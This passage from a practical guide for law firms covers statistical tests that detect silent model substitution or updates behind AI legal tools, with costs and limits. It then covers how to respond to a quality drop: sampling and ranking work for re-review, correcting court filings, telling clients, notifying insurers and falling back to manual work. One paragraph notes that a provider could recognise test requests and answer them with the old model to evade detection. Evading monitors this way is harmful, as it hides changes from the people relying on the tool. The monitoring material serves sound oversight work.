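The method relies on the fact that a model asked to choose a number, letter or colour at random picks some options far more often than others, and that these favourites differ between models. The tester asks five such questions 1,000 times each through the official API and stores the answers. To check a relay, the tester asks it each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests, and compares its answers with the stored ones.

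Suppose the official model picks the number 3 in 700 of 1,000 answers and the relay picks it in 20 of 50. If both used the same model, the combined rate would be 720 out of 1,050, or 69%, so about 34 of the relay's 50 answers should have been 3. The standard *chi-squared* test measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones:

χ² = sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

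Here the sum covers the answers "3" and "not 3" from both the relay and the official API. It comes to about 19.9, and a sum that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

The researchers then combine the p-values from the five questions with a formula that gives great weight to a very small one:

T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)]

Combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

If four questions show nothing unusual (p = 0.5 each) and the fifth gives p = 0.0001, the combined value is 0.0005. A simple average of the p-values would be 0.4, which would hide the strong result. The formula therefore works even when two models share most of their habits but differ clearly in one.

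Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. They also examined four of the claimed models in more detail, and the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. The method can also estimate the share of requests that a relay sends to a cheaper model. In simulations where half of the requests went to a substitute, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how many real relays make such substitutions.

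The test can also raise an alarm when the relay uses the right model with different settings. For DeepSeek's Flash model, changes such as an instruction to answer in lower case set off the alarm at least 99% of the time. Someone trying to prove fraud would count these as false alarms, but they might be useful to a law firm that wants to know about any change, including new instructions in the vendor's harness.

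The table compares the three methods, but the researchers tested them on different models, so the detection results are not directly comparable. For the first two methods, the detection score is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Detection in controlled tests | Findings on live services |
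|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | An API that returns logprobs | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Score of 0.92 | 37 likely changes at 189 endpoints |
| Border inputs | An API that shows the first word and allows a low temperature | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Score of 0.90 | Changes at 8 of 53 endpoints |
| Relay test | Text answers and a trusted source of the same model | $0.003 to $0.048 per check, plus $0.06 to $0.96 once for the stored answers | Over 99.5% right decisions for four models | Not tested |

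The yearly costs are based on the prices of GPT-4.1, an older model. Newer models may cost more, but even ten times the price would be trivial for a law firm.

### What these tests can't show a law firm

An update that corrects a serious fault sets off the same alarm as one that introduces a fault. The first method also detected a change at the host Chutes that was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them differed. After an alarm, somebody still has to test the model on legal questions to find out whether its answers got worse.

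Most legal products also don't give users the access these tests require. A lawyer who types "x" into a research tool won't see logprobs, can't set the temperature, and will probably get a request for more information. Even direct access to a model may not be enough. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't use border inputs on two models hosted by Amazon, because the models reason before answering and Amazon's service hides the reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests there more expensive.

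The relay test is the easiest to adapt because it needs only text. A firm could ask its legal tool the same five questions each month and compare the answers with last month's. Typing 250 requests at 30 seconds each would take about two hours, and the product might refuse to pick random numbers. None of the three studies tried its method on a legal product.

A tester who sends requests directly to the model will miss changes in the legal vendor's instructions or index. A tester who checks only the first token can also miss changes that come later in an answer. For example, Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without changing how they begin.

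General requests also miss a change that affects only certain subjects or users. Sending the letter "x" would almost certainly not have triggered Anthropic's hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5. The routing fault of August 2025 would also have been hard to detect at first. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of reaching one of those servers in a day, and one odd response out of 24 would barely have changed the average.

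A provider that wanted to hide a change could also try to recognise test requests and answer them with the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites earlier research that found software-only tests unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions. These methods therefore work best for accidental changes and for updates that a provider simply didn't announce.

### Who could run the tests for a whole profession

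Legal vendors are in the best position to use these methods, because they have direct access to the models and know which ones their products use. A vendor could run the tests every hour and tell customers about any alarm. But it might hesitate to publicise a problem that could turn out to be harmless, so an independent monitor would still be useful.

A bar association, a group of law libraries or an independent evaluator could monitor the models behind the main legal products and publish the date of every change it detected. A firm that received an alert could then run its own test questions or look more closely at recent work. Checking 50 endpoints every hour would cost $110 a year, or $2.20 per endpoint.

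Investigating the alarms would take much more work. If the 50 endpoints changed at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, they would set off about 43 alarms a year. Marking 250 legal answers after each alarm would take roughly 1,800 hours in total, about a year's work for one lawyer. Products built on closed models would probably set off fewer alarms, since nearly all the changes in that study involved open models. The monitor could also start with a few dozen questions and run the full set only if the results looked worse.

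*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that might suit a shared service. It sends one fixed set of requests to every endpoint, so the monitor doesn't have to search for new border inputs after each change. It also adds up evidence over time, much like the CUSUM charts a firm can use on its finished work. The paper presents the method as a complement to tests of specific skills, which are usually too expensive to run on many models.

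A shared monitor would need vendors to say which models and hosts they use, and model makers to allow testing and publication of the results. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal *safe harbour*, a rule that would protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. A bar association could probably meet those conditions more easily than a company that sells test results.

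## What to do when quality has dropped

After an alarm, a firm has to limit further damage while it finds out whether the tool has really gotten worse. If it has, the firm then has to deal with the faulty work it has already delivered.

### The first week

Many alarms will be false. The sampling chart described earlier, set at a threshold of 3, gives a false alarm about once every 48 weeks. If the tool gets worse once every two years, the firm will see about two false alarms for each real one.

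Rerunning the test set distinguishes a real drop in quality from a false alarm fairly well. Suppose the set has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 2.5% chance of falsely indicating one. A bad result then raises the probability of a real drop from 33% to about 94%, and a good result lowers it to about 9%. A good result is much weaker evidence if the set doesn't include the kind of task that went wrong, so the firm should also repeat the requests that produced the original errors, several times each.

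Running the same questions through a second model helps explain a bad result, provided the firm has an earlier score for that model too.

| Firm's tool | Second model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than before | Same as before | The firm's tool has declined |
| Worse than before | Worse than before | The agreed answers are out of date, the marking has become stricter, or both products share a faulty model |
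| Same as before | Same as before | A false alarm, or a fault the test set doesn't cover |

The firm shouldn't wait to restrict the tool until it has marked 250 answers, which takes about 42 hours. If the error rate rises from 4% to 8%, a firm that produces 2,000 documents a month will send out about five more faulty documents each week, even if reviewers stay as careful as before. Lawyers can stop using the tool for court filings, deadlines and contracts that are ready to sign, but keep using it for internal summaries. If all the errors concern tax, the firm may need to restrict the tool only for its tax lawyers. One named person should be able to order these restrictions without waiting for a committee.

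The next step is to find out when the drop began. On a cumulative-sum chart, the best estimate is the last time the running total was zero. Suppose the alarm sounds on June 26, the total was last zero on May 22, and the last good test run was on May 11. The firm should treat everything since May 11 as suspect, which is about 3,000 documents at 2,000 a month, because the chart's estimate could easily be off by a week or two. Faults can also start small. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault began more than three weeks before it became severe.

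The supplier needs examples it can reproduce. Such examples gave Anthropic key evidence in the Claude Code episode of 2026. A useful report includes the exact request, the time, the settings, the wrong answer, an earlier correct answer if the firm has one, and how many times the error recurred in ten attempts. A lawyer can often replace the client's facts with invented ones and check that the error still appears. The firm should ask the supplier which dates and kinds of request the fault affected.

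### Records for each document

None of this works unless the firm has kept records from before the alarm. It needs these for every document:

| Record | Use after an alarm |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Finding all the work a faulty version helped to produce |
| Date and time | Matching the work to the supplier's account of the fault |
| Prompt, including any files supplied | Repeating the request |
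| Output, before anyone edited it | Telling the tool's errors from the lawyers' |
| Reviewer and what they checked | Finding documents that had only a light review |
| Client, matter and next deadline | Deciding what to re-read first |

If the product doesn't display a version, recording the exact time lets the supplier look it up later. Records may also help with insurance. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, the insurance broker Sean Burke recommends keeping an audit trail of AI-generated content. He expects firms without documented procedures to lose access to the best terms within 12 to 18 months.

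However, the same records contain clients' confidential information. Many firms want their vendors to delete prompts and outputs quickly or never store them. This protects clients, but it leaves the vendor with nothing to examine when a lawyer reports an error from last month. In *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, Bassingthwaighte tells lawyers to read a platform's terms of service before they use it. If those terms provide for quick deletion, the firm's own copy of the prompts and outputs may be the only one left.

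A sensible compromise is for the vendor to keep prompts for a short time and the firm to keep them for a long time in the client's file, with the same limits on access as the rest of the file. Six months is too short, since a client may sue years later. But a large store of prompts is a target for hackers, and malpractice insurance may not cover claims that result from a breach. The Bar Plan's *Lawyers’ Professional Liability Insurance Policy* (2026), a standard policy from a US mutual insurer, excludes claims arising from a security breach or unauthorised access to a computer system.

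Opponents in a lawsuit might also ask for the prompts, which can reveal a lawyer's strategy. US law generally protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation, but courts have only begun to decide how far that protection covers AI prompts. A list of the firm's mistakes is sensitive too, because a client who sues would want it. Having the firm's general counsel or an outside lawyer direct the review may help keep the list privileged, though it doesn't remove the duty to tell clients about serious errors.

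### Deciding which work to reopen

Suppose the firm draws 150 of the 3,000 suspect documents at random, re-reads them, and finds no serious error. By the rule of three, up to about 2% of the documents could still be defective:

3 ÷ 150 = 2%, and 2% of 3,000 = 60 documents

The limit of 60 defective documents assumes that the re-readers notice every serious error. If they notice only 75%, the limit rises to 80 (60 ÷ 0.75). If they notice every serious error and find one instead of none, the best estimate is 20 defective documents and the limit is about 95.

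Re-reading more documents at random lowers the limit slowly. To get it down to 10 documents, the firm would have to re-read about 780 and find nothing wrong, which would take 780 hours at an hour each. A random sample is good for measuring how serious the problem is but poor for protecting clients, because a marketing leaflet is as likely to be re-read as an appeal due on Friday.

To protect clients, the firm should rank the documents by what an error would cost and how soon it will be too late to correct. Suppose the 3,000 documents fall into these groups:

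| Group | Documents | What to do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings in live cases, and advice with a deadline in the next 60 days | 90 | Re-read all, earliest deadline first | 90 |
| High-value contracts and due diligence reports | 210 | Re-read all, largest sums first | 210 |
| Other contracts and advice letters | 1,200 | Re-read a random 150 | 150 |
| Internal notes and summaries | 1,500 | Re-read only those that lawyers relied on for the work above | Few |

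An even sample of 150 would include only four or five of the 90 most urgent documents. The ranked review takes three times as long but covers all 90. If the 150 documents reviewed from the third group contain no serious error, up to about 24 of the 1,200 in that group could still be defective.

A rough calculation can help a lawyer decide which of two documents to re-read first. The value of re-reading a document is the chance of a serious error, multiplied by the chance that the error causes a loss, the size of the loss, and the chance that a correction would still prevent it. For example, an advice letter might state the deadline to appeal in a $200,000 case, with 20 days left. If there is a 5% chance that the deadline is wrong, a wrong deadline would certainly lose the appeal, and a correction now has a 90% chance of saving it, re-reading the letter is worth about $9,000. An error in a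 signed contract might cost $5 million, but perhaps only one error in 20 causes a loss, and the other side would agree to a correction 30% of the time. With the same 5% chance of an error, re-reading the contract is worth about $3,750, so the letter comes first even though the contract involves 25 times as much money.

Re-reading a whole group makes sense when a single missed error would be unacceptable, as with the 90 urgent documents, or when the sample contains more errors than the limit the firm set beforehand, for example two serious errors in 150. Sometimes the supplier's explanation allows a quicker search. If court decisions from after May 12 failed to load, the firm can list the later decisions in each field and reopen only the work they affect. It can also have software look up every citation in all 3,000 documents, since that takes little of a lawyer's time.

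In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, told a bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion contained fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm re-reviewed all its filings in the matter and found no other errors it believed to be AI-related. A review after a drop in a tool's quality would have to be larger and cover every matter in which lawyers used the tool during the suspect period.

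### Telling the court

Most states' rules on honesty towards courts follow the ABA's Model Rule 3.3. According to the ABA's *II. Candor in Context* (2016), the rule forbids lawyers from knowingly failing to correct important false statements of fact or law they have made to a court. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* has the same wording, and also requires remedial measures when lawyers learn that material evidence they offered is false.

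An alarm alone probably doesn't create a duty to correct any particular brief, because of the word "knowingly". A firm may have good reason to think that 2% of its briefs contain a false statement without knowing which ones do. Once someone rereading the briefs finds a false statement in a live case, the lawyer who signed that brief has to correct it.

A prompt and honest correction can spare the lawyer a penalty. JD Journal (2025) reports that a senior associate at the law firm Buchalter used an AI tool to polish a filing in Oregon and didn't check the citations it added. The firm quickly reported the error, corrected it and tightened its rules on AI. The judge called the conduct careless but imposed no sanctions. *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a similar result in California, where a lawyer promptly corrected a brief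 and assured the court that her firm had acted to prevent a repeat.

The partner in *Leiske v. Kidd* was just as quick, but his flawed correction gave the judge a second false filing to deal with. Seven months after the original brief, Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) observed that the problem was "only getting worse". It advises lawyers to notify the court promptly, file a completely correct version as soon as possible, take full responsibility, and explain the cause and what they have done to prevent a repeat.

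Checking a brief properly takes longer than admitting that it is wrong, so waiting to file a correct version can delay notifying the court. A lawyer can avoid this by telling the court about the errors on the first day and promising a checked version by a stated date.

Some lawyers have also made things worse when explaining or correcting their errors. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark case, the court ordered the defendant's lawyer to explain why he should not face sanctions for false citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that his response contained more false citations. In a Connecticut case, a lawyer asked to file a "corrected version" without mentioning that AI had invented material in the original. According to Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse*, the judge found that she "may not have been entirely candid".

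### Telling clients

The main guidance on telling clients about errors is the ABA's Formal Opinion 481, from 2018. Under its test, quoted in *Disclosing errors* (Humiston, 2019), a lawyer must tell a current client about an error if a disinterested lawyer would consider it "reasonably likely to harm or prejudice a client", or serious enough that a client might reasonably end the relationship. This duty applies even if the client has no grounds for a malpractice claim. For example, a lawyer must disclose missing the deadline to file a lawsuit, but not missing a minor deadline that causes no trouble.

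Deciding whether to tell clients is harder in a look-back review, because the firm only suspects errors in most of the documents. Holland & Knight's *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake* says that Opinion 481 doesn't cover suspected errors, but that a duty to tell the client may exist in some such cases. The North Carolina State Bar advises lawyers who are unsure to lean towards disclosure or to ask outside counsel, the bar's ethics staff or their insurer. A firm that finds no errors in its sample has little need to alarm 3,000 clients. But if 10% of the sampled leases had a serious error, the firm would find it hard to defend waiting to tell clients until it had re-read every lease, especially if they were about to sign new ones.

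Former clients have much less protection. Legal News' *ABA issues new guidance on what a lawyer should do* gives an example from Opinion 481, in which a lawyer reuses a three-year-old contract as a template and finds a serious error in it. If the original client is no longer a client, the model rule doesn't require the lawyer to tell them. The opinion recognises good reasons to tell them anyway while they can still avoid harm, but leaves the choice to the lawyer. According to Desteian (2026), a later opinion, number 520, considers whether lawyers must answer former clients' questions, but that is little help to clients who don't know that anything went wrong.

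Matters involving contracts and advice letters often close within weeks, so many of the people affected by a temporary fault will be former clients by the time anyone discovers it. Firms could promise in their engagement letters to tell clients about serious errors even after the work ends.

### Telling the insurer

Malpractice policies usually cover only claims made during the policy year, but The Bar Plan's policy also lets a firm report a mistake before anyone makes a claim. If the firm gives written notice of the specific act or omission, the harm it may cause and how the firm learned of it, a later claim is treated as made in the policy year when the firm gave notice. But the policy doesn't cover a claim over earlier work if, before the policy began, the firm knew "or reasonably should have known" that the work might lead to a claim.

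Under these terms, a firm that gets an alarm shortly before its policy renews could lose cover whether it does nothing or sends a vague notice. If it does nothing, next year's insurer could refuse a claim because the firm should have foreseen it. If it reports only that a tool was unreliable for six weeks, the notice may be too vague to secure cover under the current policy. The firm should therefore finish the most urgent part of its look-back review before renewal, so that it can name particular documents in the notice.

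The Bar Plan's policy doesn't settle whether 60 faulty contracts caused by one update would count as a single claim, with a single payment limit. All its examples of related errors concern work on one matter, such as one estate or the sale of one business.

*The AI mistake problem no lawyer can ignore* (Miller and Chu, 2026) recommends first repairing the mistake if possible, for example before anyone signs the document. If it can't be repaired, the firm should report it to its insurer, which typically appoints a lawyer to advise on telling the client. Opinion 481 allows a lawyer to consult the insurer before telling the client, but this justifies a short delay at most. Honesty can also help with insurance cover. Lowenstein Sandler's *Fake It Till You Break It* argues that an insurer would struggle to treat a mistake as intentional if the lawyer admitted it immediately, while a lawyer who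 defends invented cases is in a weaker position.

Insurance cover for AI mistakes became less certain in 2026. The insurance broker EPIC surveyed 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the 200 largest US law firms, and seven had seen more AI-related claims in the past year. In May, Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported that brokers had seen some sweeping AI exclusions in lawyers' policies, but that these were not yet widespread. By November, exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies generally, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

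The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI. In *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, Crawford (2026) warns that the exclusion's definition is broad enough to include a typo in a reply suggested by an email program. A firm whose policy has this exclusion could have no cover for any of its 60 faulty contracts.

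Most insurance policies don't mention AI, and The Bar Plan's list of exclusions doesn't either. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputed claims. Burke and Crawford both describe one likely dispute, in which an insurer argues that a lawyer who filed unchecked AI output wasn't providing a legal service at all. Crawford adds that policyholders can counter that insurers wouldn't need new exclusions if their existing policies didn't already cover AI mistakes. Records of who reviewed each document would help a firm answer the insurer.

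### Working without the tool

A firm can stop using a faulty tool only if its lawyers have another way to do the work. The quickest replacement is a second supplier's product, provided the firm has already tested it, approved its security and obtained any necessary client consent. The second product should also run on a different company's model, so that one bad update doesn't affect both.

Manual research takes more preparation. The firm needs to keep its database subscriptions, textbooks and library staff, even though cutting them can look like an easy way to save money while the AI tool works well. Lawyers also need practice. The evidence that AI weakens skills is mixed, but juniors who have never researched a question by hand won't have developed the skill in the first place. One inexpensive exercise is to have juniors write their own short answer before they read the tool's, so they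 can also compare the two.

Going back to unaided work could make quality worse. In Vals AI's 2025 research test, AI products scored about 80% for accuracy and lawyers without AI scored 71%. On those figures, a tool's accuracy could fall by about nine points before the lawyers did better. Unaided work is also slower, which makes the problem worse. If a task takes ten hours by hand and seven with AI, a firm that stops using AI altogether needs 43% more hours from the same staff, and its lawyers will start to rush.

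This is a good argument against banning a tool outright after a modest drop. It is weaker when the tool has started making one dangerous kind of mistake, such as giving wrong deadlines, because a lawyer can look up a deadline by hand in minutes. The Vals AI test also compared lawyers with AI products working alone, while a firm has to choose between unaided lawyers and lawyers who review a weakened tool's drafts. For most work, more review or a second supplier is probably better than no AI, and the firm can save manual work for the highest-stakes documents.

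A firm can also measure the difference itself. If its lawyers do 5% of suitable work without AI all year, they stay in practice, and the firm can check that work with the same blind review it uses for AI-assisted documents. For a firm with 2,000 suitable documents a month, that is 100 unaided ones, enough to estimate reasonably well after a year how often its lawyers make serious errors on their own. When an alarm suggests that quality has dropped, the firm can compare that rate with the rate of serious errors still getting through in AI-assisted work.

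The supplier's repair also changes the tool, so it can introduce new faults. Before lifting the restrictions, the firm should rerun the full test set and the requests that originally failed. It should then reset its chart to zero and review a larger sample than usual for the next few weeks.
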